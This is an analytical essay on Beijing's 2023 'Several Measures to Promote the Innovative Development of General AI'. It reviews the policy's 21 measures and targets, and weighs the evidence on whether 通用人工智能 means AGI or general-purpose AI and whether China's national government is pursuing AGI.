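# Beijing's 2023 general AI measures as evidence of whether China pursues AGI

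## What the Beijing measures of May 2023 say

The "Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of General AI" (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, the "Beijing measures") are a 21-point industrial policy that Beijing's city government published on 30 May 2023. The city promises to find computing power and training data for developers of large models, the broadly trained neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. It also promises to support research on these models, bring them into public services and local industry, and supervise them. On the same day, the city released a companion plan with its goals for the AI industry up to 2025. Both documents come from the city government, not from China's national government, which newspapers often call "Beijing".

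The policy would interest few people outside the Chinese technology industry if its title did not contain the words 通用人工智能. The neutral rendering is "general AI", but many translators write "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which in English means AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive tasks. So the document has become an exhibit in an argument about whether Chinese officials pursue AGI or take its dangers seriously. Four claims tend to get run together in that argument:

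1. No Chinese official document names AGI.
2. Officials who use the term do not mean human-level AI.
3. The national government is not racing to AGI.
4. Chinese officials ignore AI safety.

A person can give up any one of these four claims and keep the other three. The title of the measures is enough to refute the claim that no official document names AGI, at least if we accept the city's own translation. The Beijing Municipal Government's English text uses the phrase "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector" in its opening paragraph. The title does not refute the view that officials mean only general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task with no claim to human level, or the objection that a city's measures are not national policy. Nor does it settle the charge about safety, which depends on the contents of the policy.

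The unqualified statements about documents and about safety are debating positions, and it would be unfair to attribute them to anyone. The closest published claim to the one about documents is much milder. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide observed that the 2017 national AI plan and the documents after it "rarely mention general systems". Heide's point was that this had begun to change in the spring of 2023.

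### From February to May 2023

Beijing's city government committed itself to large models before it issued a policy with general AI in the title. On 13 February 2023, at an industry conference, its Bureau of Economy and Information Technology issued a white paper on the local AI industry. TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023) quoted the main pledge, to help leading companies build "a large model that is benchmarked against ChatGPT". Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023) described it as support for local technology giants. According to China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023), the city counted 1,048 core AI companies in October 2022, or 29 percent of the national total. The China Daily report also mentions exploring mechanisms for AI safety and for the ethics of science and technology, so the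 supervision theme was present in some form from the start.

In late April 2023 the Politburo, the 24-member leading body of the Chinese Communist Party, published a summary of one of its meetings. Such summaries guide lower levels of government. One sentence called for attaching importance to developing general AI, creating an ecosystem for innovation, and attaching importance to guarding against risks (要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险). It sets no target and assigns no task, and it uses the same verb, 重视 ("attach importance to"), for both developing general AI and guarding against risks. Heide notes that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI.

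The opening paragraph of the Beijing measures follows that sentence closely. It mentions developing the general AI sector, a suitable environment for innovation and "emphasizing risk prevention". The city had earlier released a draft for comment. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Beijing to provide computing resources to AI firms* highlighted the draft's offer of state-funded computing power and its stated aim of "grabbing and seizing" opportunities in large language models and AGI.

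Some citations date the final text to 23 May and others to 30 May. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reported that officials announced both documents on 30 May, at the closing ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in the city. Chinese government notices commonly carry a signing date some days before publication, which would explain the 23 May date. For most purposes, 30 May is the safer date to cite.

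Sources disagree more seriously about whether the policy ever took effect. The AI policy database AGORA, in its entry *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023), lists it as "proposed 2023-05-30" and not enacted. If that were right, the measures would be weak evidence of anything. The listing is almost certainly a cataloguing mistake. In July 2024 three city agencies issued a further plan for applying AI. One of its purposes, in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, was to "fully implement the spirit of" the companion plan and the Beijing measures. 王 (2026), in the newspaper China City News, gives the same account of the 2024 plan's origin. Agencies would not write a plan to implement a draft that their own government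 had not adopted. AGORA's text is also nearly identical to the city's own English version, and no editor had reviewed the machine-written summary above it.

### The 21 measures, part by part

The city's English version is condensed, and its grammar can mislead. Every measure opens with a formula such as "Beijing shall" or "Beijing aims to", and most then make "The Implementation Plan", a companion document, the grammatical subject of work the city would do, such as building data centres. The "shall" is a translator's habit and creates no legal duty. The verbs after it are more informative, since "construct" commits the city to more than "explore" does.

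**Computing power (measures 1 to 3).** Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and the city's developers were short of them. Heide suggests that American-led export controls on advanced chips had probably made the shortage worse. Measure 1 addresses what the English version calls the sector's "pressing requirements". Building data centres takes years, so the city turned first to existing commercial capacity. Under a "computing power partnership program", it would recruit cloud companies, pool the capacity they rent out, and open the pool to AI developers. Heide, working from the Chinese documents, describes a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center that would combine and subsidise computing power, apparently with priority for teams based in the city. The programme had 39 partners, according to the South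 China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*, and they were to contribute computing power, models, data, applications or investment.

Measure 2 covers new construction and names two projects, the Beijing AI Public Computing Power Center and the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center. In measure 3, the city plans a single platform to manage computing power across several clouds and different kinds of chip. It also plans faster optical links between local clusters and better coordination with surrounding regions.

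**Data (measures 4 to 6).** The city would assemble lawful basic datasets and Chinese-language corpora for training, and let companies trade data through licensed exchanges (measure 4). It would set up bases for data training and improve data labelling (measure 5), and open a crowdsourcing platform where professionals label specialised material in return for incentives (measure 6). Heide reports nine initial "data partners", including the city's Big Data Centre, and an apparent interest in opening more government records to model developers.

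**Models and technology (measures 7 to 11).** Under measure 7, the core research item, the city would support work on the basic architecture of large models, better ways to tune their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), parallel training, which splits one job across many chips, and what the English version calls "cognitive reasoning methodologies". The city would also support open-source tools. This was the ordinary research agenda of any large-model laboratory in 2023, and pursuing it doesn't require a view about human-level AI.

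Measure 8 covers software for cleaning, sorting and reviewing training data. Measure 10 covers the software between models and chips, such as compilers and distributed training systems, as well as compatibility between software and hardware.

In measure 9 the city plans open platforms for evaluating large models. Developers would submit a model, and automated tools would score it against agreed benchmarks, across several "modalities" (text, images, sound) and several dimensions of performance. Heide found in the Chinese documents that the city wanted independent, non-profit third parties to develop both the benchmarks and the methods, a detail missing from the condensed English version. Independence matters because a company has an incentive to grade its own model generously. The English wording does not distinguish tests of what a model can do from tests of the harm it might cause.

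Measure 11 is the most relevant to whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Elsewhere in the English text, "AGI" mostly modifies another noun, as in "AGI sector" or "AGI technologies", but in measure 11 general AI is itself the object of basic research. The city would support theoretical frameworks for it and three "new development paths": general intelligent agents (systems that perceive, plan and act over many kinds of task), embodied intelligence (AI that learns and acts through a body such as a robot), and brain-inspired intelligence. Heide describes this strand as research on "alternative paradigms". If the city had considered general AI just another name for the large models in measures 7 to 10, it would have had little reason to support other routes to it. Still, measure 11 is only one of 21 measures, and the English version specifies no laboratory, budget or milestone for it.

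**Applications (measures 12 to 17).** The largest part of the policy lists six fields where the city wants the technology used: government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and urban management. The uses are mostly modest and include answering residents' enquiries, directing patients to the right department, helping with diagnosis, finding new materials and drugs, controlling financial risk and sharing driving data. For finance, the city names an "open competition mechanism", in which an authority publishes a problem and selects the best team to solve it. Read alone, these six measures would seem to be about general-purpose AI.

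Measures 18 to 21 cover supervision, under the heading "Inclusive and Prudential Supervision Systems", where "inclusive" means lenient towards new products. The city would try out lighter supervision in parts of the Zhongguancun technology zone (measure 18), guide companies through security assessments and the filing of their algorithms (measure 19), tighten network and data security (measure 20), and run platforms and training on "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities" (measure 21). Measure 21 concerns ethics review of research, though its English wording makes this easy to miss. The city published two English versions of the companion plan, and one uses the same phrase where the other has "technology ethics". The English version of the measures also omits a reference to "intent alignment", getting models to do what people intend, which Heide noticed in the Chinese.

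### Money, deadlines and duties

The city's English text contains no sum of money and no deadline. This is only limited evidence that the policy lacks them, because the English version is condensed and Heide lists subsidies among the instruments in the Chinese documents. Some spending is implied anyway, since the city would have to pay to build two computing centres (measure 2) and run a partnership that subsidises computing power (measure 1). These two measures are the firmest in the policy because they come with named projects or named partners. The next firmest cover things whose existence an observer could later check, such as the platform for managing computing power, the datasets, the labelling platform and the evaluation platforms (measures 3, 4, 6 and 9). The rest of the research items and all six application measures are encouragement. The city will "support", "promote" or "explore"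 activities without committing to a specific result.

The supervision part refers to some duties on companies but seems to create hardly any. Heide reports that models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the power to sway public opinion at scale, will have to pass security assessments by regulators. Those assessments, like the filing of algorithms, come from national rules that bind companies in every Chinese city, and in measure 19 Beijing adds help with the paperwork. Measure 20 goes a little further. Under it, the city would clarify who is responsible for data security, but the English text attaches no penalty to this measure.

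The 2023 text is closer to a statement of priorities, and its figures are in a companion document. City officials have since been more specific about money. After the city issued ten measures on AI agents in July 2026, an official told the press that selected projects could each receive up to 100 million yuan, 张 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *北京推出10条举措加快智能体引领发展*.

### The companion plan and its targets

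Although the Beijing measures are better known than the companion plan, their first sentence says they exist to "fully implement" it. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) issued the plan in English as *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub*. It has 16 tasks in five groups, as Huanqiu's *北京将推动国产人工智能芯片突破* (2023) reported on its release, and domestic chips are prominent among them. The Chinese draft, Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, shows why. It lists the city's weaknesses as too little original innovation, key technologies controlled by others, a shortage of top talent and scattered commercial use. The draft also puts a vice-mayor in charge of a coordinating task force and proposes exploring a dedicated AI fund.

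The targets are for 2025. Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) gave them from the final plan:

- a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan (about 42 billion dollars), growing by more than 10 percent a year;
- related industry of more than 1 trillion yuan;
- five to ten new "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars;
- self-sufficiency in computing chips;
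- "artificial general intelligence taking shape".

Jin (2023) gives the same industrial figures in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, and shows that Beijing was one of three big cities with new AI policies in those weeks.

The draft's target for general AI is 通用人工智能雏形显现. The noun 雏形 means an embryonic or rudimentary form, and 显现 means to appear. A fair translation would be "the first outlines of general AI appear", which is weaker than "taking shape" may sound in English. The Global Times phrase for the final plan is close enough to the draft to suggest that the city kept the substance. The city appears to have toned down the neighbouring goal, from leading in theoretical frameworks for AI in the draft to having those frameworks "basically formed" in the Global Times account of the final plan. The draft mentions general AI only once, and none of its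 16 tasks has it as a stated goal, although the first includes research on general intelligent agents. Both official English versions omit the target. The phrase "have basically taken shape" does appear in one of them as a goal for 2025, but it refers to the innovation hub.

The city passed its main industrial target a year early. *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) reports that core AI industries were worth nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, about half the national total. The head of the city's Development and Reform Commission expected 450 billion yuan for 2025, according to the investor news feed Webull. 王 reports that in January 2026 the city set a new goal of more than 1 trillion yuan within two years.

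Nobody can check the target for general AI in this way, because the city attached no test to it. An official who took the term to mean large models could have declared the target met as soon as the measures were published, since ChatGPT was already on the market. But "first outlines" by 2025 was a bold forecast if the term meant human-level AI, which no one had yet built.

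## Whether the measures' term means AGI or general-purpose AI

In 通用人工智能, 人工智能 is the ordinary Chinese term for "artificial intelligence", and 通用 is an everyday adjective for things with many uses, as in 通用计算机, a general-purpose computer. The phrase doesn't literally mention human-level ability. That doesn't rule out AGI as its meaning, because the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" doesn't mention human level either, yet most English speakers now take it to imply that.

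According to Heide, translators render the term as AGI, "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. English translations of the Beijing measures' title have used all three.

### The case that the term means AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at CSET, argue that 通用人工智能 means AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they said that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that a colleague, Pei Wang, proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang added that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded that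 both sides are "talking the same endgame".

The term's history supports their reading less than they suggest, because Wang's concept was never simply human-level AI. Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction updated as recently as February 2026, stresses the "general-purpose nature of intelligence" and gives several rival readings of the "G". One is the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve, which Wang says is widely accepted but can be criticised as too human-centred. Wang and Goertzel's own definition in 2007 was a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Wang may well have coined the Chinese term as an exact equivalent of "AGI", but that would not show whether a city official in 2023 used it to mean human-level AI.

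Usage doesn't settle the term's meaning either. A bracketed "AGI" shows which English label a writer prefers, but Chinese writers apply that label to quite different things. The English abstract of a Chinese journal article, *The Technology, Economics and Culture of General Artificial Intelligence*, has "(AGI)" after the term, yet its examples are ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. CCID (2025), a research institute under China's industry ministry, used figures for the large-model market to illustrate the state of the "general AI industry". But a text on large models from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research describes ChatGPT as a first light on the road to general AI, and puts "true" general AI ten or even twenty years away.

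The Chinese philosopher Yan Hongxiu distinguishes two senses of "general" in the term: not confined to one field, and similar to human intelligence. Liu Yongmou, also a philosopher, complains that technical writers have no consistent definition and advises policymakers to examine the competing usages carefully. Hannas and Chang are right that "AGI" is a standard translation, but it can be just as ambiguous as the Chinese term.

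The city's own English version is better evidence because it comes from the government that issued the policy. The Beijing Municipal Government could have used a milder phrase, but it put "AGI" in two of the five section headings. However, the translation is loose in other places, and the translator may just have used the usual equivalent. China Daily, a state newspaper, used "general AI" when it reported the announcement three days later. The English version shows that the city was content to have the label AGI on its policy, but it is weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

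### The case for general-purpose AI

Chan (2026) challenges the AGI reading most directly in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay in the newsletter High Capacity that discusses the Beijing measures by name. Chan translates the term in their title as "General-Purpose AI" and finds that its use in the measures "hardly differs from discussions of regular AI". The city offers the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications, and does not describe a radical transformation of society. Hannas and Chang think the Chinese term is interchangeable with "AGI", whereas Chan thinks local officials use it almost interchangeably with "AI".

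Chan's description fits most of the 21 measures. But a city aiming at human-level AI in May 2023 would have wanted many of the same things. Chan notes in the same essay that many American technology leaders believe more computing power, applied to today's model designs, will lead to AGI. We should therefore expect support for chips, data and large models on either reading, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Chan's summary also leaves out measure 11, the only one about new routes to general AI.

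Chan quotes Chinese executives who used the English letters "AGI" when speaking Chinese. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities". Chinese speakers can thus use the letters to express the stronger meaning more clearly. I would not infer much from their absence in the city's measures, though, because formal Chinese government prose generally avoids foreign abbreviations.

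ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the wider dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic argues that the term in the Politburo's April 2023 sentence can mean something as mundane as general-purpose AI, and that the leaders were probably thinking of large language models, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders would surely have discussed human-level AI too. Both are guessing, since neither has a record of the discussion.

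The Believer and the Skeptic then turn to local policies, including Beijing's. The Believer points to research on brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. The Skeptic answers that the fine print emphasises "relatively boring applications" such as healthcare and urban management, and that wanting new approaches to succeed doesn't make them succeed. The point about applications is good, but the one about success is irrelevant because ChinaTalk limits the debate to what China seeks. ChinaTalk awards the debate to the Skeptic overall, but the Believer had to show that China is racing to AGI, which is harder than showing that the term means AGI. Officials could use the term for human-level AI and be in no hurry to build it.

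CSET's translators also side with the sceptics, against their colleagues Hannas and Chang. In translating the city's 2024 plan for applying AI, they rendered the measures' title with "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". In a note to an interview article by Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, they explained that either translation is possible, but that Chinese writers usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI" rather than AI that resembles human cognition. They refer readers to a 2022 study by Hannas, Chang and two others for a fuller discussion.

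The translators' note is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not fit the speaker they applied it to, Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In Yuan's account, Zhu requires general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values. His test for it draws on developmental tests psychologists give to infants. He also calls it a misconception that general AI is just big data, big computing power and large models. Zhu is describing human-like AI, which an English reader would not gather from the translation "general purpose AI".

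CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* uses "broadly capable" AI as another name for AGI, while the translators' note treats the two as different things. An English reader who relies on CSET could therefore interpret the measures' term either way.

### Two definitions from the official press

Sceptics put particular weight on an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that appeared a couple of months after the Politburo meeting and referred directly to it. As ChinaTalk's Skeptic explains, party and state media often clarify major announcements afterwards. The article's title, 重视通用人工智能发展, repeats the Politburo's words about attaching importance to general AI. According to the Skeptic, the article distinguished specialised from general-purpose AI, was about systems that can do multiple tasks, and described the technology as being in its "early stages".

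The passage that Chan reproduces gives the sceptics less support. It does begin by contrasting general AI with specialised AI, which completes specific tasks with a particular set of algorithms. But in the next sentence the writer also calls general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能) and says it can generalise and draw inferences as a person does (像人一样). The writer's example is a system that takes in text, images and speech, recalls related experience when it meets a new task, and solves the problem creatively.

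"Strong AI" is a common name for AI with human-like or human-level intelligence, and Wang lists it among the ideas related to AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic doesn't mention the phrase, and Chan quotes it without comment. ChinaTalk's Believer cites a February 2025 article in the same newspaper in which Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, described a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". If Gao meant the same thing by "strong AI" as the 2023 writer, he thought general AI had still not arrived two years after ChatGPT. But the two may have defined the term differently.

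The 2023 article therefore supports each side in part. Its contrast with specialised AI and its example of a system that handles several kinds of data fit the general-purpose AI reading. Its comparison with people fits the AGI reading, although reasoning in a human-like way is a lower bar than matching people across essentially all cognitive tasks. Sceptics can't fairly cite the article as an official clarification that human-like AI was never the goal.

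According to Heide, the state-run Economic Daily quoted the Politburo's statement and defined the term differently, as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition doesn't compare AI with humans. But the chatbots of early 2023 met it poorly, since they acted only when a user prompted them and did not keep learning from experience after training. The definition seems to describe something more capable than ChatGPT, without specifying how much more.

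### How the city uses the term

The measures do not define "general AI", so the best guide to its meaning is how the city proposes to use it. In measures 12 to 17, the city proposes that officials apply "AGI technologies" in six fields, from medicine to urban management. Only existing kinds of AI could do this work in 2023, and measure 17 identifies the technology as large models.

The city's 2024 plan for applying AI strengthens this reading. In CSET's translation, the plan covers all six fields again and applies a large model in each: one for answering policy questions, one called "Beijing Doctor" for healthcare, others for scientific research and financial risk, one to generate simulation data for self-driving cars, and a "regional-level large model" for running the city. The agencies carrying out the measures used the term "large models" for what the measures had called general AI technologies.

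The term can still reasonably be read as AGI, because "AGI technologies" might mean technologies developed on the way to AGI. Engineers use "fusion technologies" in this way for magnets and lasers, and a hospital can use the magnets before anyone has built a working fusion power plant. The city's heading for measures 7 to 11, which refers to large models and technological systems "for Orderly AGI Development", fits this reading. So measures 12 to 17 show that the term included existing models, but not that it was limited to them.

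In measure 11, the city calls for basic theory and new research paths, treating general AI as something still to be worked out. This is hard to reconcile with Chan's view that the term is almost interchangeable with "AI". Still, the city might want new paths to better general-purpose AI without aiming to match human abilities. The English heading, about uncovering AGI's potential "for further development", suggests improving something that already exists. The city was looking beyond large models, but it didn't say how far beyond them it wanted to go.

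One of those paths, "general intelligent agents", is a hint that the measures mean AGI, because the phrase is close to the vocabulary of Zhu's institute. In 2024 BIGAI presented a simulated little girl called Tongtong as the world's first general intelligent agent, and according to the institute's 2026 brochure, the city included Tongtong in its government work report that year. In an article reprinted in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, Zhu said that today's popular AI models are not truly intelligent. City officials who celebrate Zhu's work have encountered the stronger meaning of the term, but they may not use it that way themselves, since a city can praise a local laboratory without adopting its philosophy.

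The clearest later evidence is the city's plan for embodied intelligence in 2025 to 2027. The first sentence of the consultation draft, Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, calls embodied intelligence an important technical path to achieving general AI (实现通用人工智能的重要技术路径). The verb 实现 means "to achieve", which implies that general AI does not exist yet. Large models are part of this path, since the city wants to build one as a robot's "brain" that can understand its surroundings and break complex tasks into steps. A later task in the draft, exploring robots that discover and plan tasks on their own, is close to Zhu's second requirement.

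Chinese AI companies describe the same route in terms of AGI. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Z.ai, described it as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from the results of its actions.

The draft's targets are much more practical. By 2027 the city wants at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale applications and total production of more than 10,000 robots. The final plan, released on 28 February 2025, kept these numbers, according to the technology news site ijiwei. The draft mentions general AI only in its opening sentence, as the reason that embodied intelligence matters, and none of the targets measures progress towards it. The companion plan of 2023 had the same pattern.

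### What remains of the first two claims

The claim that no Chinese official document names AGI is false by the city's own translation. Official use of the Chinese term also predates the measures. Chan finds it once in the 2017 national AI plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories. A defender could reply that 通用人工智能 does not mean AGI and that the city's translator chose badly. That reply is the second claim, about what officials mean, and it needs its own evidence.

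The evidence supports only a weaker form of that second claim. When Beijing's officials write about using general AI, they mean large models. They also had a reason to adopt the grander term without changing their plans. The city was already committed to supporting a rival to ChatGPT when the Politburo endorsed "general AI", and putting that phrase in the title of a policy for large models would have been an easy way to show that the city was following the national line.

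However, the claim doesn't cover everything officials mean by the term, because in measure 11 and the 2025 draft, general AI is a goal beyond the models of the day. Neither text sets that goal at human level. The measures therefore don't prove that Beijing seeks AI to match people across essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard the city never wrote down. They also don't prove that it wants only better chatbots, because measure 11 sets a goal beyond that.

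## Whether a city's policy shows what China's national government wants

Even if Beijing's city officials had human-level AI in mind, a city doesn't set goals for the country. Its policy could still be evidence of what the national government wants if the city was carrying out national instructions or trying out an idea that national planners later took up.

The city was certainly responding to a national signal. China's leaders often announce a priority in a few words and leave provinces and cities to work out the details. Heide describes the city as "leading the implementation" of a national policy shift, and the city published the measures about a month after the Politburo's sentence on general AI. Beijing ranks as a province, and its party secretary in 2023, Yin Li, was a member of the Politburo, so the city's leaders probably had a good idea of what that sentence meant. The draft companion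 plan from the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission also opens with a promise to carry out national decisions, but it describes these as decisions on "new-generation AI", the broad term from the 2017 national AI plan, rather than general AI.

Local governments compete for companies, investment and the approval of their superiors, so they have their own reasons to take up a national slogan, and they sometimes overdo it. DigiChina's *Forum*, on technology in China's newest five-year plan, describes how they raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often with little regard for local power supply or demand. Anyone who judged national demand by those data centres would have overestimated it. A local policy on general AI likewise shows what officials thought their superiors would reward. The policy is some evidence of national priorities, but it doesn't amount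 to a national plan.

### The case for a national strategy

The fullest argument that the measures are part of a national pursuit of AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. (In the title, "Beijing" means the national government.) Its account starts in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, made AI that generalises well a research aim. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should venture into uncharted areas of AI. Local governments then turned these aims into projects, starting with the city of Beijing. Jamestown calls the measures "the first systematic subnational policy document" to treat AGI as achievable. Other provinces followed, and by the summer of 2025, according to Jamestown, AGI was part of national industrial strategy.

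Jamestown also argues, in response to those who point out how much Chinese policy is about applications, that the Communist Party wants both AGI and the widespread use of AI, and that each helps the other. In its view, applications bring economic growth and political legitimacy in the short run, while basic research could lead to AGI under China's own control. If so, a policy focused on using AI in areas such as hospitals and traffic management would not be evidence against an interest in AGI.

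National bodies have backed research on human-like AI, and we don't need the measures to show it. The best evidence in this account is BIGAI, Song-Chun Zhu's institute, which opened in 2020, three years before the measures, with support from the city and the national ministries of science and education. Jamestown describes BIGAI's task as basic research towards agents with core human cognitive abilities. According to the institute's brochure, in 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a national key laboratory with general AI in its name, and Zhu started a training programme for general AI researchers with the education ministry's support.

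A government with a large science budget can support a laboratory whose goal is a long way from certain without making that goal national strategy. Chan lists BIGAI, a similar institute in Chongqing and a new AGI research centre at a university in Hefei, but still concludes that the national government isn't racing to AGI.

The rest of Jamestown's case relies on generous readings. The article correctly quotes the 2017 plan's reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论), but later says, wrongly, that national policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" general AI by name. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, because an early mention supports the idea of a long-standing national interest. But Chan thinks the plan uses the term only "in passing", and one research topic is weak evidence that AGI is a national objective.

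Jamestown's evidence from 2025 is weaker. At a meeting in June, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate work on "general large models" (通用大模型). This is an ordinary name for general-purpose AI, but Jamestown concludes from the meeting that AGI is now written into industrial strategy. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, a programme for using AI across the economy with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. None of the passages Jamestown quotes contains the term 通用人工智能, and Chan says the initiative does not directly refer to AGI. Jamestown leaves out the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, which links the national leadership to the measures better than anything in the article.

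### Other provinces, and the money

Several other local governments adopted the term "general AI." ChinaTalk's Believer mentions Anhui and Guangdong, which announced initiatives to pool computing power and data for large models. The Skeptic concedes that these local policies were the first to focus specifically on general-purpose AI.

Jamestown reports that Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition in the city of Wuhu with more than 300 project teams. Some winners could get large subsidies if they set up locally. Inner Mongolia held its own general AI competition in December 2023. In April 2025, Shanghai issued a notice on general AI that listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as subfields.

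So many places use the term that the wording of Beijing's title can't have been one drafter's whim. They were most likely all responding to the same national signal, but in different ways. Anhui used general AI to attract businesses, as a province might use any fashionable technology, while Shanghai's subfields, like Beijing's measure 11, go well beyond chatbots.

CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in Wuhan supports "China's march to general AI". This may be correct about how AI develops, and Beijing's plan for embodied intelligence rests on a similar assumption. But the argument is less useful for working out what a government wants, because it would make almost any policy for using AI count as a pursuit of AGI.

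ChinaTalk's Skeptic looks at budgets instead. After the Politburo's sentence about AGI, the industry ministry included "AGI" in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used for training AI, by 2025. American companies were building clusters about a hundred times larger, with 100,000 chips. The Skeptic says an earlier national "megaproject" for AI had spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

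The Believer cites a much larger sum, the 1 trillion yuan (about 140 billion dollars) that the state-owned Bank of China promised in January 2025 to support AI over five years. The main economic and technology ministries attended the event where the bank made the promise. The Skeptic replies that the money would also go to robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and other industries. Even the full amount, 28 billion dollars a year, was well below the 100 billion a year that the Skeptic gives as the intended budget of Stargate, an American data-centre project.

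The Skeptic has the stronger argument here. A bank's plan to finance a whole industry is weak evidence about AGI, while the ministry's projects show what national officials were prepared to do under that specific heading. But those projects date from soon after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show what the government wanted by 2026.

### What the city did next

Beijing's later policies offered money for several of the 21 measures. In a 2025 draft policy for Zhongguancun Science City, the city's main technology district, officials offered up to 300 million yuan (about 42 million dollars) a year to subsidise computing power for companies developing large models. Companies using Chinese computing power could get back up to half of what they spent on it. The draft also encouraged suppliers to connect to a citywide public computing platform, similar to the pooling of capacity in measures 1 to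 3.

The same draft set aside up to 300 million yuan a year for "disruptive" technology, including "new paths" such as brain-inspired intelligence and new basic designs for large models. This is close to measure 11, and it shows that officials were willing to fund such research as generously as computing power. We can't tell how much would go to alternatives to large models, because the budget also covers work on large models. According to ijiwei, city officials said in February 2025 that Beijing had set up a far larger fund, a 15-year government investment fund of 100 billion yuan for AI, robotics and other future industries.

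The city's targets are mostly about applications. Under its 2024 "AI+" plan, the city aimed for three to five foundation models, 100 industry-specific models and 1,000 successful uses by the end of 2025, according to 王. CSET's summary of the plan lists surveillance, censorship, party propaganda, healthcare and education among the fields where the city would use AI.

"General AI" has also become less prominent in Beijing's policy. In 2023 it was the city's name for the whole policy, but the action plan released on 5 January 2026 is for an "AI innovation highland" (人工智能创新高地), without the word "general". According to 王's report, the plan has nine actions for different parts of the AI industry and a two-year target for the industry's size. In September 2026 the city published a digital economy plan with a new measure of efficiency, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces)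 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which it wants to raise from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. These titles and targets can't prove that the city has lost interest in general AI, which was a goal of its embodied intelligence plan even though the plan's title didn't mention it.

### Chan's three tests of a race

Chan looks at the national government itself, asks what it would do if it were racing to AGI, and gives three reasons to think it isn't. Chinese leaders are unsure that today's kind of AI can lead to AGI. They don't think the first country to reach AGI will win everything, because China has often caught up quickly in other technologies. And they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a break in human history.

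China could in principle be racing toward AGI in secret, but Chan thinks this is unlikely because officials and company founders use the term so openly. Chan proposes three tests based on the government's actions: whether it imports as many advanced chips as it can, takes control of the country's computing power, and makes companies keep their best models closed. In February 2026, Chan found that it was doing none of these.

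Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would hardly have done that, but one preparing for a longer contest might, because Washington could cut off the supply again. Chan's description of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in chips fits this possibility, and Chinese companies already had 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025. The restrictions are good evidence that the government isn't rushing to build AGI, but they don't show that it has no interest in AGI.

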